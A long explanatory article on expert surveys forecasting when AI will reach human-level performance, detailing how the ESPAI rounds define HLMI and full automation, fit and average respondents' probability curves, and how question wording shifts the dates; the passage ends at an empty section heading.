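# Expert surveys of AI timelines and forecasts about forecasts

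## What the surveys ask and what they have found

Expert surveys of AI timelines ask people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate when machines will match or outdo people across the whole range of human work. Researchers have run them since 1972. The largest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four times since 2016 with nearly identical questions. In 2016 the respondents, taken together, gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By December 2024 that date had moved up to 2042.

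*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, treats the AI timeline as a key question because it determines how long society, regulators and developers have to solve safety problems.

Expert surveys have now been running long enough that people also try to predict their results, such as the year the next round will produce. In some newer projects, experts forecast what a group of experts will later conclude. Both are forecasts about forecasts, which readers easily mistake for forecasts about AI.

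### Probabilities, median dates and horizons

Suppose that in 2025 someone asks an engineer when people will first land on Mars. Naming a single year would hide how unsure the engineer is, so the engineer gives a 10% chance of a landing by 2035, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2090. Each of these is a probability forecast, a statement of how likely an event is by a given year.

Plotted by year and joined, the three points form a cumulative probability curve. The curve can rise or stay level but never fall, since a landing that has happened by 2035 has also happened by 2050. The rise between two points is the probability of a landing in that period. This engineer gives a 40% chance to the fifteen years from 2035 to 2050 and another 40% to the forty years after that. The last 10% covers any later landing and the possibility that nobody ever goes.

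The median date is the year by which the forecast gives a 50% chance that the event has happened, here 2050. The horizon is the number of years from the survey to the median date, here 25. On these numbers, a landing after 2050 is as likely as one by then, and a landing in 2038 or 2075 would not be very surprising, so the engineer is not predicting that the landing will come in 2050 itself.

Date and horizon can also move in opposite directions. If the engineer gives 2052 as the median date when asked again in 2030, the date has moved two years later, but the horizon has shrunk from 25 years to 22. A journalist could accurately report either change.

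### Two definitions of human-level AI

AI Impacts asks its main question in two forms. The first is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is about full automation of labor (FAOL), reached when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) documents the questions, which have barely changed between rounds.

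Both definitions set a high bar. A machine that does nearly everything well, or does everything well but at very high cost, falls short of HLMI. But the instructions exclude some obstacles that might otherwise delay the date. Respondents should ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and consider whether machines could do the work, not whether people would adopt them. If machines could do all the work of a bank but customers insisted on human tellers, the tellers would not count against HLMI.

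AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that all the estimates also assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", a condition press reports tend to omit. A researcher who thinks a major war might set the field back by decades should leave that possibility out of the answer. The published dates are therefore probably somewhat earlier than the dates the same people would give if they counted every possibility.

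Respondents put full automation of labor (FAOL) decades later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). This is surprising because an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, so one would expect machines that can do every task to be able to do every occupation. The wording of the questions has a lot to do with this gap.

### From Michie's poll to the present

Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, ran the earliest well-known poll in 1972. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years would pass before computers showed intelligence at an adult human level. Most chose twenty years, fifty years or more than fifty. The poll did not collect probabilities, so the answers are hard to compare with those from later surveys. A reply of "fifty years" might have been a best guess, or a date by which the respondent was fairly sure such computers would exist.

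Interest revived in the late 2000s, at first in small gatherings. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel polled 21 people at the 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. They asked about several milestones, including passing the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, and doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize. Many respondents expected human-level AI within a few decades, but people who attend an AGI conference are more likely than most to believe that it is coming.

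For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at the AGI meetings in Oxford in December 2012, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. About 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by a date between 2040 and 2050, depending on the group, and a 90% chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom use the same term as AI Impacts but apply it to any machine that could do the work of most professions no worse than a typical person does. That is a much easier target than ESPAI's, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, so the two sets of dates are not directly comparable.

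AI Impacts and its collaborators ran the first ESPAI round in 2016. They wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 researchers answered. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) presented the results. Later rounds followed the same approach of surveying a whole population of published researchers rather than the attendees of a particular event.

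Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a related survey in late 2019, again with a different threshold. They asked when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Nearly 300 researchers answered, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. The team also resurveyed some of the 2016 participants. Their median date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the shift to mean much.

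AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, 2023 and December 2024. For the latest round, it emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at any of six major venues in 2023, according to Portfolio. About one in ten replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

Each ESPAI round surveys a new group of people, with some overlap, so results can change between rounds because different people answered, as well as because people changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), launched in 2025, instead surveys the same experts repeatedly. LEAP's questions also tend to be more specific than ESPAI's, and many concern the next few years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median LEAP expert expected AI's effects by 2040 to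 be comparable to those of a "technology of the century".

### The four ESPAI rounds

| Round | Fielded | Respondents | HLMI median date | Horizon | FAOL median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | mid-2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years | about 2138 |
| 2022 | mid-2022 | 738 | 2059 (sometimes 2060) | 37 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 |

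The dates in the table come from aggregate forecasts, each of which is one probability curve computed from many respondents' answers. Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability, much like the engineer with the Mars landing. The analysts then fitted a curve to each person's three points and combined the curves. So 2042 is the year in which the combined curve crosses 50%, and quite possibly no individual researcher gave it. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the fitting and combining in detail.

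Adamczewski advises against reducing the curve to the year it reaches 50%. In the 2023 round, for example, the HLMI curve reached 50% in 2047 but had already reached 10% by 2027, less than four years after the researchers answered. The 10% date is more useful than the 50% date to someone who has to prepare for early arrival.

In the HLMI column, the median date moved only two years earlier between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts also correctly described the timeline as about eight years shorter, because it was measuring the number of years remaining, which fell from 45 to 37 mostly because six years had passed. The median date then moved twelve years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which were only fourteen months apart, and another five years earlier before the end of 2024.

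The horizon fell by 27 years over the whole series. Eight years of that fall would have happened even if nobody had changed their mind, because eight years passed between 2016 and 2024. The other 19 years reflect a shift to an earlier forecast date, which needs explaining.

The FAOL date has moved less steadily. Between 2016 and 2022 it moved 26 years later, while the HLMI date moved slightly earlier. The FAOL date then moved 48 years earlier in one round and another 18 years earlier in the next. It is still 56 years after the latest HLMI date, and Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers find it unclear why the gap is so large. For the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives 100 years as the median individual answer for even odds of full automation, but the aggregate curve did not cross 50% until about 122 years out. The same answers can thus give different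 dates, depending on how an analyst summarizes them.

The 2022 HLMI date appears in print as both 2059 and 2060. The original announcement put the 50% point 37 years after 2022, which gives 2059. The 2023 results described 2047 as thirteen years earlier than the previous survey's date, which gives 2060. Rounding is the most likely cause. A point 37 years and some months after the summer of 2022 falls at the end of 2059 or the start of 2060, and a small adjustment in the curve-fitting would also be enough to move it into 2060. The discrepancy explains why some accounts give the drop between the two rounds as twelve years and others as thirteen, but it doesn't affect the trend.

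AI Impacts ran its 2024 survey in December of that year, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as forthcoming in October 2025. They came out in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, when the answers were more than eighteen months old. (The project's home page calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the previous year's survey had 2,778 respondents.) The respondents answered before seeing what AI systems did in 2025 and 2026, so the 2042 estimate reflects what researchers believed at the end of 2024 and may differ from what they believe now.

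AI Impacts also asks respondents when AI will manage particular tasks, how fast progress will be and how good or bad the consequences may be. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". On a separate question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median answer doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, and the mean in 2024 was 18.3%, according to Portfolio. Expected dates have thus become earlier as estimates of the danger have risen, though this doesn't show that one caused the other.

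The researchers disagree about how fast AI should be developed. When AI Impacts asked them in 2024 which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

### Forecasts about AI and forecasts about experts

Every forecast in the table is first-order, meaning that it is about the world. When a researcher gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2042, that forecast can be checked against what machines can do in 2042. LEAP includes many first-order questions with clearer tests than HLMI. One was how likely AI is to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of the experts put the likelihood at 81% or more and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

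A second-order forecast is a forecast about a later forecast or judgement. It can be about a later survey, such as what median HLMI date the next ESPAI round will produce, or whether that date will be earlier than 2042. Traders on one prediction market have already bet play money on what probability of extremely bad outcomes a coming ESPAI round would report. The market's creator had to extend the deadline because the 2024 results were slow to appear.

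Other forecasts are about a later judgment by experts. For example, a panel member might estimate today what share of the panel will decide in 2030 that AI progress has been rapid. The panel's votes then settle the question, without any direct measurement of AI. This is useful for important questions that have no agreed way to measure the answer, such as whether progress has been rapid. Forecasters also have to consider both what the evidence will be and how the panel will interpret it.

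A researcher's first-order and second-order forecasts can differ without being inconsistent. For example, a researcher who gives 2035 as the median date for HLMI, but believes that most colleagues change their minds slowly, can reasonably predict that the next ESPAI round will produce a date around 2040. That prediction is correct if the survey produces such a date, regardless of when or whether HLMI arrives.

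A forecaster might also be right about the technology and lose the bet because AI Impacts invited a different mix of researchers, changed a question, or fitted the curves in another way. Such changes can move the published date without affecting when HLMI arrives. But second-order questions resolve much sooner. A forecast about the next survey can be checked once its results are out, while a forecast of HLMI by 2042 may not be settled until 2042.

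## How individual answers are turned into one date

In the 2023 round of ESPAI, 1,714 researchers gave usable answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached a 50% chance of HLMI, which was 2047. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) documents the procedure and links to the anonymized answers, so anyone can redo the calculation with different choices. When Adamczewski did so, most of the choices barely changed the 50% date, but one changed it by about 25 years.

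### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, in one of two ways. Half were given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half were given three periods and estimated the probability that HLMI would be feasible within each. The periods were 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, but 10, 20 and 50 for full automation of labor (FAOL). The 40-year period was a mistake in an earlier round, and AI Impacts kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.

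Some people misread the form and gave probabilities that fell as the years went on, which is impossible. Some of them also gave three probabilities that added up to 100, as if dividing the chance among separate periods. The analysts dropped these answers along with incomplete and non-numerical ones, which removed about 1,350 of the 17,793 answers to the timing questions. If someone typed 2033 where the form asked for a number of years, the analysts read it as 10. They recorded "never" as 100,000,000 years.

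Data processing can slightly change the resulting date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, preprint) reports that small code changes and better data cleaning, not rounding, moved the 2022 survey's date from 2059 to 2060.

Three points don't make a curve, so the analysts fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a standard family of curves for waiting times, with two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. The probability density at t years after the survey is

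f(t) = t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) · θ^k)

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. The cumulative curve F(t) is the area under f between 0 and t, or the probability that the event has happened within t years. For a respondent who gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ at times t₁, t₂ and t₃, the analysts chose the k and θ that made this sum of squared errors as small as possible:

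(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

A gamma curve often fits the answers well. Among the people who named years for HLMI in 2023, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 reaches those probabilities at about 4.9, 20 and 53 years.

The curve also implies beliefs that the respondent never stated. Between the points, it can't show two separate periods when HLMI is likely, because a gamma distribution has at most one hump. It therefore can't represent a researcher who expects HLMI within ten years if current methods are enough, but otherwise not for another fifty. Beyond the last point, the curve always rises toward 100%, so the method treats every respondent as certain that the event will eventually happen.

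This matters most for FAOL. Among the people who gave probabilities for fixed periods, the median answers were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. Someone who gave exactly those answers has not said when the chance would reach 50%. A gamma curve with k = 2 and θ = 94 fits the answers almost perfectly and reaches 50% after about 158 years, in 2181. A Weibull curve, another standard two-parameter curve, reaches 50% after about 142 years if it passes through the same 2% and 10%. But someone who thinks full automation has a 10% chance of becoming possible by 2073, and will otherwise never be possible, could have given the same three answers and would have no median date.

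### Averaging the curves

The next step is to average everyone's probabilities, year by year. With n respondents, the aggregate curve is

A(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the headline horizon is the time T at which A(T) = 0.5. In 2023 this gave 24 years for HLMI, hence 2047.

A small example shows how this differs from other ways of combining forecasts. Suppose that three respondents, A, B and C, have median dates 10, 20 and 200 years away, and that each has an exponential curve, the simplest gamma curve (k = 1). For a respondent whose median is m years away, the probability of arrival within t years is

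F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

so the chance that the event has still not happened halves every m years.

| Years after the survey | A (median 10) | B (median 20) | C (median 200) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.0% | 29.3% | 3.4% | 27.6% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 50.0% | 6.7% | 43.9% |
| 25.5 | 82.9% | 58.7% | 8.5% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 96.9% | 82.3% | 15.9% | 65.0% |

The average reaches 50% when the three remaining chances of non-arrival add up to 1.5:

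2^(−T/10) + 2^(−T/20) + 2^(−T/200) = 1.5

At T = 25.5 the terms are 0.171, 0.413 and 0.915, which add up to 1.499, so the averaged curve crosses 50% at about 25.5 years. The median of the three medians is 20 years, and their mean is (10 + 20 + 200) / 3, or about 77 years. Any of these three figures could reasonably be called "the group's forecast", and all three come from the same answers by A, B and C.

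If C now says "never", the mean of the medians becomes infinite, or about 33 million years under AI Impacts' coding. The averaged curve still crosses 50%, at 29 years, because C only contributes a zero to the average. This is why Grace and colleagues reported that the number they used for "never" made no difference. But with one person in three at zero, the average can never rise above 67%, so the group has no date for an 80% chance.

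An early outlier also has a limited effect on the averaged curve. If C's median stays at 200 years but A's drops from 10 years to 1, the averaged curve crosses 50% at about 16.9 years instead of 25.5, while the median of the medians remains 20. An averaged curve can therefore give an earlier or later date than the middle respondent.

The real answers contain much bigger outliers than C. In the half of the 2023 sample that named years, the median answer for an even chance of HLMI was 20 years and the mean was 1,310. For a 90% chance, the median was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000. Four answers of "never" among the 875 people in that half would be enough to produce that mean. Averaging years doesn't give a useful result with data like these, which is a good reason for AI Impacts to average probabilities instead.

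### What changes when the choices change

AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announces Adamczewski's report and its open-source code, so AI Impacts' reanalysis and Adamczewski's are the same work. The earlier analysis depended on notebooks that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order. The new code lets users change the curve family or the averaging method and see how the results change, and AI Impacts plans to use it for later rounds.

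Adamczewski first examined how well the individual curves fit. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two of a respondent's three points but will usually miss the third. In some of the worst cases, it matched two answers exactly and was far off on the other, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance by 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a later arrival from one in ten to about one in five thousand.

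Adamczewski blames the squared-error rule, which treats a gap of five percentage points as equally bad everywhere. Moving someone from 50% to 55% is a minor change, but moving them from 94% to 99% removes five sixths of the remaining chance. The alternative is log loss. For a stated probability p and a fitted probability q, the penalty at each point is

−[p · log(q) + (1 − p) · log(1 − q)]

which grows very large when q approaches 0% or 100% and p does not. Adamczewski also tried "flexible" curves that pass through all three points exactly.

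Neither change made much difference to the aggregate. Bad fits distorted more than 15% of the individual curves, but most of the rest were acceptable, and the 50% answer was never the worst-fitted one. Adamczewski admits to not fully understanding why the effect is so small. The result is reassuring about the use of the gamma family, but less reassuring about the assumption that the event is certain to happen eventually, because trying different smooth curves does not test that assumption.

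The choice between mean and median matters more, though mostly at probabilities away from 50%. Median aggregation takes the middle respondent's probability in each year instead of the average. Taking the middle respondent's date at each probability gives the same curve. A respondent gives at least 50% by 2050 exactly when their own median date is 2050 or earlier, so ranking people by probability or by date picks out the same middle person.

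In every case that Adamczewski plotted, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it. Most respondents see almost no chance of FAOL by 2040 or 2060, but a minority who give high probabilities pull the mean up. Most are nearly certain that full automation will be possible by 2500, and a minority of doubters hold the mean down. The median curve is therefore steeper and makes the group look more confident. Adamczewski uses the median mainly because the two ways of calculating it give the same result, but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

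A third option, which many forecasting researchers prefer, is the geometric mean of odds. The analyst converts each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root. This gives more weight to extreme forecasts than the ordinary mean does. Forecasts of 1% and 10% combine to about 3.2%, and forecasts of 0.1% and 10% to about 1.0%, whereas the ordinary averages are 5.5% and 5.05%. But a single answer of exactly 0% makes the result 0%, and in nearly every year some of the ESPAI curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. The method therefore works only if the analyst first moves the extreme probabilities away from 0% and 100%. Adamczewski found that raising every probability below 10% to 10% and lowering every one above 90% to 90% before applying the geometric method gives roughly the same result as the ordinary mean. This adjustment discards a lot of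 information, since the survey asks people directly for their 10% and 90% dates.

Whether to combine HLMI and FAOL affects the 50% date more than any other choice. Adamczewski treats them as two wordings of one question, pools the answers before aggregating, and resamples the smaller FAOL group so that both groups count equally.

| Estimate from the 2023 data | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
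|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues published 2116 as the 50% date for FAOL, slightly later than the 2110 in Adamczewski's table.)

When HLMI and FAOL are kept separate, Adamczewski's curves and averaging method give nearly the same 50% dates as the original method, so pooling the two must account for almost all of the 26-year shift from 2047 to 2073. The 20% and 80% dates are 55 years apart in the last row, compared with 79 for HLMI alone. This narrower range is due in large part to using the median, and does not show that the experts agree more than the first two rows suggest.

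The pooled date of 2073 is a better headline than the HLMI date of 2047 only if HLMI and FAOL are the same event. If they are, the gap between their dates comes from the wording, and reporting only one is hard to justify. If respondents understood them as different events, 2073 is not a forecast of either one. Adamczewski, who has "moderate" confidence in the choice to pool, also defends it on the practical ground that readers will remember a single number whatever analysts do. Of the seven papers Adamczewski found that quoted the HLMI or FAOL date, six quoted only HLMI. But pooling also moves the 20% date from 2031 to 2048, so someone who takes the HLMI question at face value and wants to prepare for an early arrival would lose 17 years of warning by relying on the pooled date.

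### How many experts hold the headline view

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the 2023 result as "a median estimate" of a 50% chance by 2047. The date comes from the averaged curve and need not match any expert's answer, although "median estimate" suggests the opinion of the expert in the middle.

Individual answers vary very widely. On Adamczewski's combined estimate, the middle half of respondents gave a 1% to 60% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048, and a 25% to 100% chance that it would be feasible by 2103.

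Some of this range comes from pooling answers to differently worded questions, so it overstates how much respondents disagree about AI itself. But the range is still wide among people who answered the same question. Of those who named a year for an even chance of HLMI, about 15% gave 7 years or less (2030 at the latest) and another 15% gave 50 years or more (2073 at the earliest). So roughly three in ten were at least 17 years away from the headline date of 2047. If the answers in between were spread smoothly on a logarithmic scale, a little under a fifth of the group was within five years of 2047 and a little over a third within ten. The true shares may be higher, since people like round numbers and 20 years would mean 2043, but most of these researchers probably still gave a date more than a decade away from 2047.

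The other half of the sample, who were asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, were no closer to agreement. The middle 70% of their answers ranged from 4% to 75%. Asking about one familiar job doesn't reduce the disagreement much. When respondents estimated the chance that machines could fully replace retail salespeople by 2043, the middle half of answers ranged from 30% to 90%.

For FAOL, the average can be an answer that hardly any respondents gave. Adamczewski's histograms for 2080 and 2100 show one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. A reader who sees only a mean somewhere in the middle could easily mistake this split for agreement that the odds are about even.

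The published charts can give a false impression of agreement because they surround the aggregate curve with a narrow 95% confidence interval. This interval shows how much the average might have changed if AI Impacts had drawn a different sample of similar people. It was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger, and Grace and colleagues warn that the narrowing does not mean opinions had converged. A band wide enough to contain 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

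Researchers may not realize how much their forecasts differ. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI will arrive, 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and only 10% "a lot".

The average may still be useful as a forecast. Grace and colleagues point out that when answers differ so much, only a few can be close to the truth, but the average of many noisy guesses is sometimes fairly accurate even when most of the guesses are poor. That works when the errors cancel out. If most respondents err in the same direction, for example because they all read the same news, averaging 1,714 answers doesn't remove the shared error.

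## How the wording of the question changes the answer

Averaging can't remove an error caused by a question's wording, because everyone who answers a given version reads the same words. AI Impacts has exposed this kind of error by asking about human-level AI in several ways. The clearest case is the gap between the question about tasks (HLMI) and the one about occupations (FAOL). The forecasts were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL in 2023, and 2042 and 2098 in 2024.

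### Why the two dates conflict

The argument that FAOL can't come later than HLMI has three premises:

1. Once HLMI exists, machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
2. Every occupation is either one complex task or a set of tasks.
3. Machines that can do all the tasks in an occupation better and more cheaply can do the occupation better and more cheaply.

Once high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists, machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which is what full automation of labor (FAOL) means. So FAOL must be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. But in the 2023 results, the forecast probability of HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, while that of FAOL doesn't reach even 20% until 2051.

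The first premise is the definition of HLMI, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the other two premises or question how respondents understood the words. "Every task" includes a head nurse's decisions about what matters most at a given moment, as well as giving injections and writing rotas, so such decisions don't show that a job is more than its tasks. But a respondent might read "task" narrowly, as something like folding laundry or translating a page, and AI Impacts asks about 39 such tasks in the same survey. HLMI would then be easier to achieve and could come well before FAOL, but 2047 would no longer be a forecast of HLMI as AI Impacts defines it.

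Another possibility is that "machine intelligence" makes people think of mental work, while "occupation" makes them think of manual trades too. The definition of HLMI covers all tasks, not only intellectual ones, as the blogger thezvi stresses in *AI Impacts Survey*. But manual trades don't seem to have been the main obstacle in respondents' minds. When AI Impacts asked the FAOL group to name an occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable, Grace and colleagues found that the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Respondents also expected machines to be able to wire a new house before HLMI arrives.

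FAOL requires only that machines "could be built" for each occupation, whereas HLMI requires machines that can do the work. This difference doesn't explain the conflict either. If it matters at all, it makes FAOL easier to reach, which makes the conflict worse.

Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so an expectation of slow adoption should not explain the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* misses this when it describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may also have overlooked the instruction, since they read it partway through a survey that takes about 16 minutes. If so, their answers could reflect what thezvi suggests, which is that they expect people to bar AI from at least one job.

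### Different people answered the two questions

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent either the HLMI or the FAOL question. The 2023 forecasts of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL therefore came from different groups, so the conflict between them does not mean that any respondent gave inconsistent answers.

Because the questions were assigned at random, the group averages can still be used to estimate the minimum share of researchers who would answer inconsistently. Among the people who estimated the chance of arrival within 20 years, the average answer in Adamczewski's tables is 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. The HLMI group would probably have averaged about 12% if it had received the FAOL question instead. Across all researchers, the HLMI answer is therefore about 22 points higher on average, when it should be no higher. One person's two answers can differ by at most 100 points,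 so at least 22% of researchers would put the events in the impossible order if they answered each question separately. The real share is probably much larger, because few people would give 100% for HLMI and 0% for FAOL.

If the same people saw both questions side by side, many would presumably notice the problem and change an answer. It would be very useful to know whether they would move their HLMI forecast later or their FAOL forecast earlier.

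The conflict also appears in questions that don't use the word "all". Before answering about FAOL, the same group estimated when four individual occupations would be automated, and their dates for two of these, surgeon and AI researcher, were later than their date for HLMI. This is inconsistent because HLMI could presumably do AI research. The 2016 survey had the same problem. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports median estimates of 80 to about 124 years for automating the job of AI researcher, depending on where respondents had studied, compared with 45 years for every task.

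The forecast date for a single task can even be later than the date for HLMI, which covers all tasks. The technology news site VentureBeat lists a 2023 forecast of 27 years for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, compared with 24 years for HLMI. The difference is small, and a problem no human has solved arguably isn't a task that human workers do. The dates for surgeons and AI researchers are harder to reconcile with the HLMI date.

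### Naming a year or naming a probability

Respondents who are asked for probabilities give later forecasts than those who are asked for years. Half of the respondents name years for set probabilities (the fixed-probabilities form), and half give probabilities for set periods (the fixed-years form). Answers to both forms are points on the same probability curve, so a person with a settled forecast would give matching answers.

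In the 2023 survey, respondents asked to name years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while those asked for probabilities gave it a 50% chance within 34. AI Impacts' headline date would have been 2040 if it had asked only for years and 2057 if it had asked only for probabilities, instead of 2047. That 17-year difference is larger than the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

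Respondents gave later forecasts for when machines could fully replace retail salespeople if they were asked for a probability rather than a year. One group gave the chance that this would be possible by 2043, and the median answer was 50%. Another group named the year when the chance would reach 50%, and about 85% of them named 2043 or earlier.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found an effect of similar size in their 2019 survey. After they adjusted for respondents' backgrounds, those asked to name years gave timelines 57% shorter than those asked for probabilities. That would shorten a 40-year timeline to about 17 years.

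The two wording effects add up, as the median answers from 2023 show:

| Question | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 years | 30% |
| FAOL | 70 years | 2% |

Researchers were assigned to groups at random. Those in the top left group typically gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within 20 years, while those in the bottom right group typically gave a 2% chance.

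The form of the question may affect answers because the fixed-years form suggests a scale. Respondents who see "10 years", "20 years" and "40 years" may take these as the normal range and give low probabilities to the early dates, whereas respondents asked to name the years are not shown a range. Forecasting researchers had documented the difference before 2016, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports no clear guidance on which form is more accurate. The survey team therefore averages the results from the two forms, which is reasonable when there is no basis for choosing, but a different mix would have given a different date.

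### What might explain the gap between tasks and occupations

Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap". Curve-fitting didn't cause it, because the gap is already there in the raw answers in the table. The form of the question didn't cause it either, because the gap appears in both forms. Random assignment makes it very unlikely that the FAOL question went to more skeptical people.

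Grace and colleagues point to two differences between the sets of questions. One is that AI Impacts told only the HLMI group to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption. Someone who fears a major war could therefore sensibly give a later date for FAOL. But for such fears to explain the whole drop from a 30% chance within 20 years to a 2% chance, respondents would have to think it about 93% likely that disruption would block automation that would otherwise have arrived in that time. The missing instruction may explain a little of the gap, but hardly most of it.

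The other difference, in what respondents did before the question, is a more promising explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable and gave a date for it. The HLMI group did not go through these steps.

A theory from psychology suggests why the steps could matter. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, according to which people judge descriptions of events, and an event seems more likely when its description spells out the ways it could happen. For example, people tend to give a higher total probability to death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause, taken separately, than to death from "natural causes". In the theory, the judged probability of an event F against its alternative N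 is

P(F) = s(F) / (s(F) + s(N))

where s is the support for each, roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. Breaking N into parts tends to raise s(N).

F is full automation by some date, and N is that at least one occupation still needs people then. If both start with equal support, P(F) is 50%. Thinking about surgeons, AI researchers and the hardest job of all brings to mind several ways automation could fall short. If this triples s(N), the support for N, P(F) drops to 25%, although the respondent has learned nothing new about AI. The phrase "every task" doesn't bring a particular obstacle to mind, so HLMI keeps its higher probability. The late date for AI researchers fits this account, since respondents may not think of AI research until they are asked when it will be automated.

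AI Impacts has not tested this explanation directly. Everyone who got the FAOL question in 2023 answered the occupation questions first, so the data can't separate the effect of the list from the effect of the word "occupation". Researchers could largely separate the two by asking one random group about FAOL without the list, and another about HLMI after a list of difficult tasks.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the list matters. Among people who named years, the average horizon for FAOL shortened by about 38 years between 2022 and 2023, after the analysts excluded the most extreme answers. The horizon for the hard-to-automate occupation that respondents had just named shortened by about 32 years, while the horizon for truck drivers barely changed. This suggests that people base their FAOL date on the hardest job they have just considered. The estimate for the hardest job is very imprecise,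 though, with a confidence interval of about 5 to 59 years.

Basing the answer on the hardest job is also logical, since full automation can't come before the last occupation is automatable. But thezvi thinks that researchers probably reason far more clearly about HLMI, and advises readers to treat 2116 as meaningful only in comparison with answers to similar wordings. thezvi's main argument is that machines able to do everything better than people, including AI research, would not leave some occupation out of reach for another two generations. That is a strong objection to believing both dates, but it doesn't show that 2047 is the better one, since the FAOL group had at least thought about the obstacles that determine when every occupation can be automated.

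Another question in the survey gives some support to the earlier date. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, and projected the same pace forward. If an area had covered a quarter of the distance in five years, it would need another fifteen. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But this is an estimate for a typical research area, and the last task to be automated may be much harder.

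### Whether respondents hold a stable forecast

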